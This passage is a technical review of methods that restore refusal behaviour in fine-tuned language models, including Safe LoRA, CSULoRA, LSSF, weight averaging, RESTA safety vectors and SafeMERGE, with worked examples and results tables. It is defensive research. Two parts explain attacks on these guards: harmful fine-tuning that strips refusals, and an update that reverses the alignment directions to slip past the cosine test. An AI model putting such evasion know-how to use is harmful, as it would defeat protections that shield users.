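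Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the training data is adversarial. They also prove that training on the task converges and that the loss of safety stays within a bound. The example with two weights suggests why such results are possible. The part of the task gradient that remains after the removal still points towards lower task error, so small enough steps keep reducing that error. Progress stops when no permitted direction reduces it further, and the error may then be higher than unconstrained training would have reached.

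A limit on gradients is still weaker than a projector inside the layer. A step that leaves the refusal error unchanged to a first approximation can still change it slightly through curvature, and these changes can add up over the hundreds or thousands of steps in fine-tuning. Adam and similar optimizers also rescale each entry of the gradient, which can bring back some of the component that the projection removed. GuardSpace avoids both problems for the directions it blocks, because its projector applies to the finished adapter regardless of how training produced it. Its weakness is that these directions are fixed, whereas a gradient method can re-estimate them as the model changes.

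## The case for projecting the trained update afterwards

The case for correcting an update after training is mostly practical. A customer trains an adapter with ordinary software, and the provider repairs it in seconds or minutes. The provider can choose the strength of the repair after seeing how much fine-tuning has damaged safety. If the first attempt reduces task performance too much, the provider can quickly try again from the original adapter, whereas fixing a badly chosen training constraint requires another training run.

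The drawback is that training can no longer make up for what the projector removes, so a good repair has to remove very little, or only what the task doesn't need.

### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

Safe LoRA works from the alignment matrix V, the aligned weights minus the base weights, and needs no further training. Hsu and colleagues assume that V marks out the directions that carry alignment. They suspect that refusals weaken because fine-tuning moves the weights away from those directions. For each matrix with an adapter, they proceed as follows:

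1. They compute V for that matrix.
2. They build the projector Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the textbook formula for projecting onto the space that the columns of V span.
3. They multiply the trained update by Ĉ and measure the cosine between the result and the original update, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

$$\cos = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C \Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\ \lVert \hat C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

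4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise they leave the update alone.

The corrected adapter is no larger than the original, because ĈBA is the same as (ĈB)A and only B has to change.

The threshold is there because projecting every layer lowers task performance. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, with some harmful examples mixed in. They put adapters on the 64 query and value matrices of the attention layers. At a threshold of 0.35, seven of these matrices (about 11%) needed projection, and projecting them lowered the summary score by less than a point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in up to 35% of its adapted matrices. Hsu and colleagues attributed this to weaker alignment in Llama-3, which would make V a poorer guide.

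The number of matrices projected also depended on the data, rising from 7 to 18 and then 34 as the harmful share of the training set rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%. Supporters of post-hoc repair have this kind of adjustment in mind. It requires measuring the damage first, so a provider who wants to tune the method needs harmful test prompts, even though the projection itself uses none.

### The exact projector does nothing in a square layer

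There is a problem with the formula in step 2. If V is square and has full rank, it has an inverse, and so does its transpose. The inverse of VᵀV is then V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, which gives

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

When V is square and has full rank, the projector is the identity matrix. V's 4,096 independent columns span the whole 4,096-dimensional output space, so every update equals its own projection, every cosine is 1, and no layer fails the test. If V has lower rank, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

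The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat are all 4,096 by 4,096. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, so VᵀV cannot have full rank and has no inverse. The formula could have an effect in a matrix with more outputs than inputs, such as those that widen the activations in a feed-forward layer, but these tests used no adapters on such matrices.

Yet the exact projector appears to work in the results Hsu and colleagues report. After training on harmful examples alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness grade of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exact projector lowered it to 1.18. For the model trained on Alpaca, it lowered the grade from 2.25 to 1.06. Multiplying by the identity would have left both grades unchanged, so the experiment cannot have used the matrix in the formula.

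Rounding error is one possible explanation. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio of V's largest singular value to its smallest, and inverting the result at ordinary precision can give a very inaccurate inverse. Alternatively, the software may have discarded very small singular values, which would produce a true projector onto the stronger directions of V. The description of the method isn't detailed enough to settle the question.

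### What the faster form does

The main results don't depend on that formula anyway. Computing the exact projector took 2.17 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that took 8.6 milliseconds:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

If those times are for a single matrix, the 64 matrices would take over two minutes with the exact form and about half a second with the faster one. The faster form's scores match Safe LoRA's main results on harmful data, and the paper's overview of the method uses this form.

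However, C gives each direction its own weight, so it is not a projector. The alignment matrix has the singular value decomposition V = UΣRᵀ, with singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ. This gives VVᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so C multiplies the part of an update along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖. A projector would multiply it by either 0 or 1.

Suppose the alignment matrix of the toy layer is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

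Its singular values are 0.3 and 0.1, and its norm ‖V‖ is the square root of 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.316. The exact projector is the identity. The faster form multiplies the first direction by 0.09/0.316 = 0.285 and the second by 0.01/0.316 = 0.032. An update of (1, 1), which shifts the output equally in both directions, becomes (0.285, 0.032). The cosine between the two is

$$\frac{0.285 + 0.032}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.286} \approx 0.78$$

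Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.8 the update fails the test and Safe LoRA replaces it with one a fifth as long.

The same update can pass or fail depending on the singular values of V, regardless of what the update does. If the second singular value were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the cosine for (1, 1) would be 0.93. An update spread evenly over all directions has a high cosine when the singular values are similar and a low one when a few of them dominate. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter for some models than for others, even if their adapters are equally harmful.

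### Why it works may have little to do with alignment directions

C also depends on the size of V. Doubling V doubles C but leaves an exact projector unchanged, because the columns still span the same space. For a square layer, the average of the weights σᵢ²/‖V‖ equals the root-mean-square entry of V, which is 0.158 in the toy layer. In a real layer of this width, the layer's weights are typically a few hundredths, and alignment training usually changes them by much less, so the average is probably below 0.01. Applying C then nearly deletes the layer's adapter, unless the update lies along the few strongest directions of V.

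The published results fit this reading. When Hsu and colleagues applied C to every adapter in a Llama-2 model trained only on harmful examples, attack success returned to the original model's 3.03%, and the score on a chat benchmark returned to 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original.

Hsu and colleagues also built V in two ways, once from the base model and once from a copy of the chat model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. The first version contains everything that instruction tuning taught the model, while the second should contain mainly the loss of refusals. They found that the model was almost equally safe with either version, and concluded that users can rely on the public base model. But this result would also be expected if the exact contents of V hardly matter.

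Their reason for projecting every adapter in the harmful case is open to a similar doubt. The similarity score between the original update ΔW and the corrected update CΔW was 0.45 for the harmful dataset and 0.80 for Alpaca, and they took the low score as a sign that the model had learned in an unsafe direction. But the score falls as the distance between the two updates grows. If C removes nearly all of ΔW, that distance is roughly the size of ΔW, and the low score may only mean that harmful training changed the weights more than training on Alpaca did.

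When only seven of the 64 adapters fail the test, Safe LoRA may amount to nearly switching off those seven and leaving the other 57 unchanged. That could still be a useful repair if the cosine picks out the right seven. The experiments don't include a control that deletes the same adapters, or seven random ones, which would show how much V contributes.

The test is also odd compared with the training-time methods, because Safe LoRA keeps only the part of an update that lies inside the directions that carry safety, while GuardSpace and SaLoRA keep updates out of those directions. Safe LoRA's approach makes sense if movement within the alignment subspace is harmless, but the cosine doesn't depend on the update's sign. If fine-tuning undid alignment training completely, so that ΔW = −V, the layer would return to its base weights. The cosine would still be 1 with an exact projector and 0.96 with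 the faster form in the toy layer, so the update would pass at any threshold in use. A rank-8 adapter can't cancel all of V, but it could cancel the eight strongest pieces, and that update would normally pass too.

Ordinary harmful fine-tuning doesn't seem to take this route, or Safe LoRA would have failed in its own tests. An attacker could take it deliberately, though, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method might adapt to it.

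Other researchers have had mixed results with Safe LoRA. *Selective Generalization* reports that it did worse than the other methods in tests on Qwen3-8B, though the paper notes that it has the advantage of working after training. A language model judged how well aligned the answers were, which is a broader question than whether Qwen3-8B refuses. The best results came from two methods that act during training, one of which penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities.

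### Shrinking parts of the update instead of replacing it

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, keep the alignment matrix but change what happens next. They take only its strongest directions, enough to cover 95% of the total squared singular values, which avoids the full-rank problem. They also use both sides of V. Its output directions give a projector P_L and its input directions a projector P_R, and together these split the update into four blocks:

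$$\Delta W = P_L\Delta W P_R + P_L\Delta W\bar P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W\bar P_R$$

Here P̄ = I − P. The first block has both its input and its output in the alignment subspace V, the next two each have only one of them in V, and the last has neither.

CSULoRA leaves the first block alone and shrinks the other three. For each of these, it looks for the matrix X that stays close to the original block D while paying a penalty λ for its size:

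$$\min_X\ \tfrac12\lVert X - D\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert X\rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives X − D + λX = 0, so X = D/(1 + λ). The blocks are perpendicular, so we can solve each one separately, and the correction needs no training loop.

The penalty for a block is its energy (the sum of its squared entries) divided by a reference value, which is the energy of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total energy. Suppose the four blocks have energies of 1, 2, 2 and 5, with the fully aligned block first. The reference is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the penalties on the last three are 1.33, 1.33 and 3.33. CSULoRA multiplies the two mixed blocks by 0.43 and the outside block by 0.23. The energy of the whole update falls from 10 to about 2, which is a large reduction even though the method is called "soft". The 5% term stops the method from deleting any block entirely. Even if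 nothing in the update matched V, each block would keep at least 1/21 of its size.

The corrected update can have up to twice the rank of the original adapter. A final SVD cuts it back to the original rank, so the user can load the repaired adapter like the old one. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues point out that their method needs no threshold chosen on validation data. It still uses two fixed numbers, the 95% and the 5%, but neither had to change between the two models they tested.

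Those tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it, fine-tuned on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. The task score is the average of four accuracy measures from IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model obeys constraints such as a required format. Attack success is the share of AdvBench prompts that the model did not refuse.

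| Task score / attack success (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 73.57 / 2.69 | 76.50 / 2.50 |
| Plain LoRA | 82.96 / 60.58 | 84.42 / 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 80.89 / 62.12 | 85.06 / 4.04 |
| SaLoRA | 81.59 / 40.58 | 85.00 / 54.62 |
| RESTA | 66.47 / 5.19 | 63.57 / 6.54 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 / 1.73 | 85.78 / 1.35 |

CSULoRA brought attack success slightly below the aligned model's on both Llama and Gemma. It kept about 60% of plain LoRA's gain on the task on Llama, and scored higher than plain LoRA on Gemma. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stayed within 0.1 points of plain LoRA on Llama and rose by 1.2 points on Gemma. These are strong results for a correction that uses no training and no harmful prompts.

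They also show that a fixed threshold can be unreliable. Safe LoRA nearly restored Gemma but left Llama slightly worse than plain LoRA on both measures. The threshold of 0.5 is the default in the released Safe LoRA code. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that 0.35, which had worked for Llama-2, altered so few matrices that the result was almost the same as plain LoRA. The comparison is fair for anyone who planned to use the default, but a little unfair to Safe LoRA, because a provider who saw 62% attack success would presumably raise the threshold and try again.

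The same experiments offer some evidence on whether these methods work by deletion. One baseline, a pruning method, removes the adapters from ten layers selected by distance from the alignment subspace. Attack success stayed at 52.31% on Llama and 50.19% on Gemma, so deleting a few adapters selected this way was clearly not enough here. CSULoRA changes every adapter, and it might work because of which directions it shrinks or simply because of how much it shrinks them. A run that shrank each update by the same amount in all directions would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

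The scores come from a single random seed, two small models and a keyword judge. CSULoRA, too, ignores the sign of an update, so an update that reversed the strongest directions of V would fall entirely within the fully aligned block, which the method preserves exactly. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe their subspace as a proxy that may be incomplete or mixed up with things other than safety, and they don't claim a guarantee.

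### Setting a limit on safety loss

The cosine in Safe LoRA and the energy ratio in CSULoRA measure how an update sits relative to V, not safety itself. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much the finished update has degraded safety. It then selects the parts of the update that keep the most task performance while holding the total safety loss under a limit, and adds a compensation vector to offset the remaining loss. The method is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service and cannot control the size or content of the datasets customers upload.

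With a limit of this kind, a lightly damaged model should keep nearly all of its update and a badly damaged one should lose more, without anyone having to decide whether to project 7 matrices or 34. How well the repair works then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety consistently on four varied datasets and didn't reduce the gains from the benign ones.

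### Adding safety back along a few directions

Safe Delta's compensation vector suggests another option, leaving the customer's update whole and adding something to counteract it. RESTA adds a full safety vector, which in the table above restored most of the refusals but pushed the task score below that of the untuned model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LSSF* that such a vector combines a movement towards safety with a general suppression of the model's abilities. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, applies the projector to the safety vector instead of the customer's update, and tries to add back only the movement towards safety.

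Zhou and colleagues compute the safety vector by fine-tuning the aligned model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracting the resulting weights from the aligned ones. They build the projector by running 128 other harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model, recording each layer's outputs, and finding the strongest output directions with SVD. They then project the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the weights of the fine-tuned model being repaired.

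The number of directions LSSF keeps varies by layer. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared singular values, that direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy. LSSF keeps the strongest directions until their contributions pass a set share η of the total entropy. Suppose three directions account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the squared singular values, and η is 0.5. A rule based on the shares themselves would stop after the first direction. The first contributes only 31% of the entropy, so LSSF also keeps the second, which brings the total to 71%. The entropy rule gives more weight to weaker directions, and it keeps more of them in layers whose activity is spread widely.

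Zhou and colleagues tested the method on models whose training data included harmful examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with refusal rates on AdvBench. The first two tasks are classification, scored by accuracy, and the third is medical question answering, scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Task score / refusal rate | AG's News | Yahoo Answers | Medical questions |
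|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.86 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.44 / 0.11 |
| RESTA | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.91 |
| LSSF | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.99 |

The task scores barely changed, so LSSF did not achieve its refusal rate by making the model refuse everything. LSSF and RESTA differed less on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where both reached 0.92 accuracy on AG's News with refusal rates of 0.99 or higher.

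A separate experiment gives better evidence that the projection separates safety from other abilities. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset for resisting jailbreaks. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but scores fell from 68.29 to 20.03 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 81.65 to 35.01 on IFEval. They then took the difference between the two models, projected it, and added it to the original. The resulting model refused just as often and scored 68.52 on BBH and 81.88 on IFEval. DARE, which deletes random entries of the difference and scales up the rest, did not help, leaving BBH at 20.03. Scaling down the full difference might have helped, but the comparison did not include that.

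The minimum number of directions needed is less clear. On the fine-tuned models, refusals approached 100% only when η was above 0.8, and a layer may need many directions to reach that share. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result at η = 0.5 by giving the strongest directions an extra weight above 2.5. Their formula squares the weight, so the strongest direction then enters at more than six times its original strength. As in the faster form of Safe LoRA, the final matrix is a weighting rather than a projector, and a provider who uses it has to tune both the number of directions and their weight.

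## The case for merging the fine-tuned model with a safer one

In the simplest form of merging, the provider averages the weights of the aligned model with those of the version a customer has fine-tuned from it. Unlike projection, this doesn't depend on finding good directions.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, argue that merging avoids the need for safety-training data. Developers rarely publish theirs, and replacements written by other language models may be of lower quality. But anyone who fine-tunes an open model already has the aligned weights, which hold the results of that training. Averaging these with the fine-tuned weights requires no harmful prompts, base model or further training. Farn and colleagues also found that the merged model usually keeps most of what the fine-tuned model learned, and sometimes outperforms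 it on the task.

### Averaging is the same as shrinking the update

If λ is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, the merged weights are

$$(1-\lambda)W + \lambda(W + \Delta W) = W + \lambda\,\Delta W$$

The two weighted copies of W sum to W, so averaging multiplies the update by λ. With a LoRA adapter, the provider can get exactly the same result by scaling BA by λ, as *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) notes for models that search video. Averaging B and A separately would give a different result.

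This shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. In the toy layer, the full update moved the harmful prompt's output from (4, 4) to (4.4, 4.8) and shifted the output for the task input (1, 0) by (0.3, 0.6). Setting λ = 0.5 halves both changes, giving an output of (4.2, 4.4) for the harmful prompt and a task shift of (0.15, 0.3).

Averaging can still help, because a model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal as long as the second output for the harmful prompt is at most 4.5, and the model gets the task right once the second output for the task input has risen by at least 0.25. The full update gives 4.8 on the harmful prompt, so the model no longer refuses. At λ = 0.5, the output for the harmful prompt is 4.4 and the output for the task input rises by 0.3, so the model refuses the harmful prompt and does the task. Any λ from about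 0.42 to 0.62 would work. But if the task needed a rise of 0.4, λ would have to be at least 0.67, and no average could meet both conditions.

The provider's choice of which model to average with also matters. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruct models with its own base model, for reasons unrelated to refusals, and the merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen fell as the base model's share grew.

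### Three models and four tasks

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three instruct models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, using three random seeds for each combination of model and task. They used 10,000 examples for each of the reasoning, medical and code tasks, and a smaller set of function calls for the tool-use task. They assessed the answers to AdvBench and HEx-PHI with WildGuard, a safety classifier. They tried nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety.

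The table gives the task score followed by the harmful rate on HEx-PHI. The reasoning and code scores are accuracies, while the medical answer and tool use scores measure similarity to a reference answer, multiplied here by 100.

| Task score / harmful rate (%) | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 12.4 | 69.2 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.4 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 38.9 | 57.4 / 4.1 |
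| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 / 1.2 | 74.2 / 11.7 | 75.3 / 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, tool use | 89.8 / 1.2 | 89.9 / 3.5 | 92.7 / 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | 29.0 / 0.0 | 39.2 / 0.5 | 40.1 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medical | 51.5 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 1.9 | 52.4 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 / 0.0 | 52.6 / 5.8 | 53.0 / 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tool use | 72.8 / 0.0 | 88.0 / 0.1 | 87.9 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 / 9.1 | 65.9 / 17.9 | 67.0 / 12.3 |
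| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 52.7 / 9.1 | 57.5 / 12.4 | 57.2 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 85.9 / 9.1 | 88.1 / 8.0 | 89.4 / 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 93.6 / 9.1 | 93.7 / 8.1 | 94.9 / 9.4 |

The merged model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned one in nine of the twelve cases, and lost at most 0.3 points in the others. Its harmful rate was lower in ten cases on HEx-PHI and in eleven on AdvBench. These are good results for a method with one setting, although on Llama-3 its harmful rate was still two to five times the aligned model's.

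The higher task scores suggest that ordinary fine-tuning had often changed the model more than the task required. The clearest example is Llama-3 on tool use, where the full update barely improved on the aligned model and a smaller one gained almost three points. In cases like this, shrinking the update does not reduce task performance. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, did not work as substitutes. On Llama-3 reasoning, the harmful rate on HEx-PHI was 36.0% with dropout and 30.7% with weight decay, well above the 12.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

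As λ varied, task score and harmful rate followed a fairly smooth curve in most settings, so a provider can pick a compromise. However, choosing λ by task score alone is risky. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. A LoRA update is small compared with the weights it changes, so the arc and the line nearly coincide, and SLERP should give almost the same model as averaging at the same λ. Yet for Llama-3 on medical answers, SLERP had a task score of 57.9 and a harmful rate of 24.3%, compared with 57.4 and 4.1% for plain averaging. The λ chosen in validation was probably larger for SLERP, in which case the larger λ raised the task score by half a point and the harmful rate by 20 percentage points.

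Merging can restore abilities that a repair aimed only at refusals may not. Fine-tuning had also made Llama-3 worse at following detailed instructions, and merging restored this ability nearly to its original level. However, the training data was all benign, and the researchers tested only direct harmful requests, without jailbreaks.

*SafeMERGE* includes a less favorable test of plain averaging. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 54.6% to 77.0%, and averaging brought it back down to 65.7%. The harmful rate on DirectHarm, a set of plain harmful requests, rose from 14.2% to 22.1% and then fell to 17.7%. Both changes shrank by roughly half, as they would if behavior did follow the weights in proportion. Llama-2-7B-Chat did better on the same task, keeping 69% of its accuracy gain while losing 80% of the added harm. (The paper gives a merging weight of 0.5,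 but its formula leaves the exact λ unclear.)

### Adding a safety vector

RESTA tries to cancel the harmful part of an update and leave the rest alone. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* treats the update as a useful task change T minus some multiple κ of a safety vector S. Adding S back with strength γ gives

$$W + \Delta W + \gamma S = W + T - (\kappa - \gamma)S$$

If γ equals κ, only the task change remains. Nobody knows κ for a given customer, so the RESTA experiments used γ = 0.5 throughout.

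To get S, the RESTA researchers fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's. They didn't use the alignment matrix as S because it doesn't isolate safety. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a drawback of subtraction is having to first train a model to show the unwanted behavior.

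Suppose that in the toy layer this gives

$$S = -\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Repair | Harmful prompt's output | Shift for task input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.4, 4.8) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Averaging, λ = 0.5 | (4.2, 4.4) | (0.15, 0.3) |
| Safety vector, γ = 0.5 | (4.2, 4.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Safety vector, γ = 1 | (4, 4) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Safety vector, γ = 1.5 | (3.8, 3.6) | (0, 0) |

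At γ = 0.5, the safety vector protects the output on the harmful prompt as well as averaging does and keeps more of the task shift. At γ = 1, it gives the same result as the null-space projector. At γ = 1.5, it erases the task shift and pushes the output on the harmful prompt past its original value. Averaging with λ between 0 and 1 can't overshoot because the result always lies between the two models.

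The original experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on five datasets covering three languages, code and maths. With LoRA, the repair reduced the average harmful rate on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, from 33.6% to 13.2%. With full fine-tuning, the rate fell from 22.2% to 4.7%, compared with 2.2% for the aligned model. The 100 training questions came from CatQA, so HarmfulQA, which covers different topics, is a fairer test. On HarmfulQA, the rate with LoRA fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. The repair lowered task scores by a relative average of 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

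Later work has found the strength hard to set. *TRACE* (2026) considers a provider who applies one value of γ to every customer. Raising γ lifted the rate of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4% for a customer who had trained on purely harmful data, but it also cut accuracy from 50.4% to 6.3% for a customer with harmless data. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in a clinical assistant built on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding a safety vector at full strength cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to 13.5% and its score on medical questions from 50.6% to 20.7%. Because refusals fell along with accuracy, an oversized correction can evidently break the model instead of making it overcautious.

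One response is to set the strength based on the customer's update. *EnchTable* (2025) first scales down a safety vector that is too large overall, then adjusts it layer by layer according to how much it interferes with the task update. This should reduce overshooting if the measured interference is a good guide to lost task performance.

### Merging only some layers

SafeMERGE uses the similarity test from Safe LoRA to decide where to intervene. An adapter that passes the test stays as it is. If it fails, SafeMERGE replaces it with a weighted average of itself and the matching adapter from a separately trained safe model:

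$$\lambda\,\Delta W + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W^{\text{safe}}$$

To make the safe model, the SafeMERGE researchers fine-tuned the same aligned model on harmful prompts with safe answers, taken from a public dataset. They tried four amounts of data and kept the safest result. These are the harmful rates on DirectHarm:

| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
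| None (aligned model) | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% | 15.5% | 11.1% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 2,500 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.7% |

Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough, and using 2,500 gave slightly worse results on every model. The provider can reuse the safe model for every customer who starts from the same aligned model.

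The first row shows why an off-the-shelf instruct model may be a poor partner. Plain averaging pulls the customer's model back towards the aligned one, so the result probably won't be much safer than the aligned model, and Qwen-2's aligned model already answered 18.2% of these requests unsafely. *SafeMERGE* also warns against assuming that Mistral-7B-Instruct is safe. With a safety-tuned partner, Llama-3.1 gave unsafe answers to 8.8% of requests after GSM8K training, below the aligned model's 11.3%. *SafeMERGE* adds that an off-the-shelf instruct model was not sufficient as a reference for the similarity test on Qwen-2, but it gives no figures, and the same passage describes instruct models as already well aligned.

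Raising the test's threshold causes more adapters to be merged, which generally improves safety and lowers task accuracy. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, where SafeMERGE merged 28 of the 64 adapters in Llama-2 and 34 of the 56 in Qwen-2. Merging as few as eight substantially reduced harmful answers. The best values of λ were between 0.6 and 0.9, so even the merged adapters kept most of the customer's update. Shrinking fewer than half of Llama-2's adapters by 10% to 40% seems unlikely to restore refusals on its own, so the safe model's contribution probably accounts for much of the improvement in safety. Merging the same layers with the aligned model instead, at the same weights, would test this.

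Some evidence suggests that the choice of layers matters. When the researchers chose layers by the distance between each update and its projection, Llama-3.1 scored 42.1% on GSM8K with a harmful rate of 17.4%, compared with 78.5% and 8.8% when they used the cosine. But 42.1% is far below the 73.8% that the model scored before any fine-tuning, which is surprising for an average of two working models. Something other than the choice of layers may have gone wrong in that run.

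Seth and colleagues compared the three methods below, none of which they developed, on their clinical assistant after tuning each method's strength. "Task arithmetic" here means adding a safety vector obtained by training the model on human preferences.

| | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
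| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE did best overall but recovered only about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. It also needed a threshold of 0.95, well outside the range that worked in the original tests, so a provider would have to retune the threshold for a new model. These results come from one run on one model, but they are consistent with *SafeMERGE*'s finding that merging selected layers reduces task accuracy less than changing all of them.

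### Learning which changes to undo

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, make the choice for each parameter separately. Their method, SOMF, multiplies the update entry by entry with a mask M:

$$W + \lambda\,(M \odot \Delta W)$$

Parameters with a mask value of 0 return to their aligned values, while those with a mask value of 1 keep their fine-tuned change, scaled by the merging weight λ.

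SOMF learns the mask from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt:

1. It gives every parameter a trainable number, which sets the probability that the parameter's change will stay.
2. It draws a mask from these probabilities. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so during training SOMF uses values in between.
3. It runs the merged model on the answer pairs and adjusts the probabilities to make the safe answers more likely relative to the unsafe ones.

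The model's own weights never change during this process. In effect, SOMF is safety training that can only undo parts of the customer's update, which limits the new damage it can do. But it loses the main advantage of plain averaging, because the provider needs preference data and a training run for each repair.

Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had safety-trained themselves. GPT-3.5 compared each answer with one from the original, unaligned model, and the score reflects how often it rated the new answer less harmful. On CatQA, the average score across five fine-tuning tasks fell from 76.2 to 37.2 after LoRA training. RESTA raised it to 52.1, and the better version of SOMF raised it to 77.1. On BeaverTails, SOMF reversed a little over half of the drop in score and RESTA almost none. GSM8K accuracy was 10.3% before the repair, 10.5% with SOMF and 7.1%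 with RESTA.

The results were less consistent for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that Yi and colleagues trained in full. After training on code, its score on CatQA was 11.1. SOMF raised it only to 19.2, while RESTA raised it to 42.2. These are preference scores from an older judge on small models, so they don't show how many harmful requests each repaired model would answer.

### One notation for shrinking, selecting and projecting

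With ℓ as the index of a layer, these repairs differ in what they add to the aligned weights:

| Repair | Added to the aligned weights | What the provider must choose or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | λΔW_ℓ | One number for the whole model |
| Layer selection | λ_ℓΔW_ℓ | One number per layer |
| Directional projection | ΔW_ℓP_ℓ | One matrix per layer |

SafeMERGE is layer selection with a safe update added wherever λ_ℓ is below 1. Some directional repairs also add something. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, leave the customer's update whole and strengthen a refusal direction r, computed as the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. If W_ft is the fine-tuned weight matrix and Π projects onto the outputs that harmful prompts use most,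 the new weights are

$$W_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W_{\text{ft}}$$

The addition is large for inputs whose outputs resemble those of harmful prompts and small for others. On a medical version of Llama-2, a simpler form without the projector Π cut the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, from 31% to 4%. That result supports the refusal direction but doesn't test Π.

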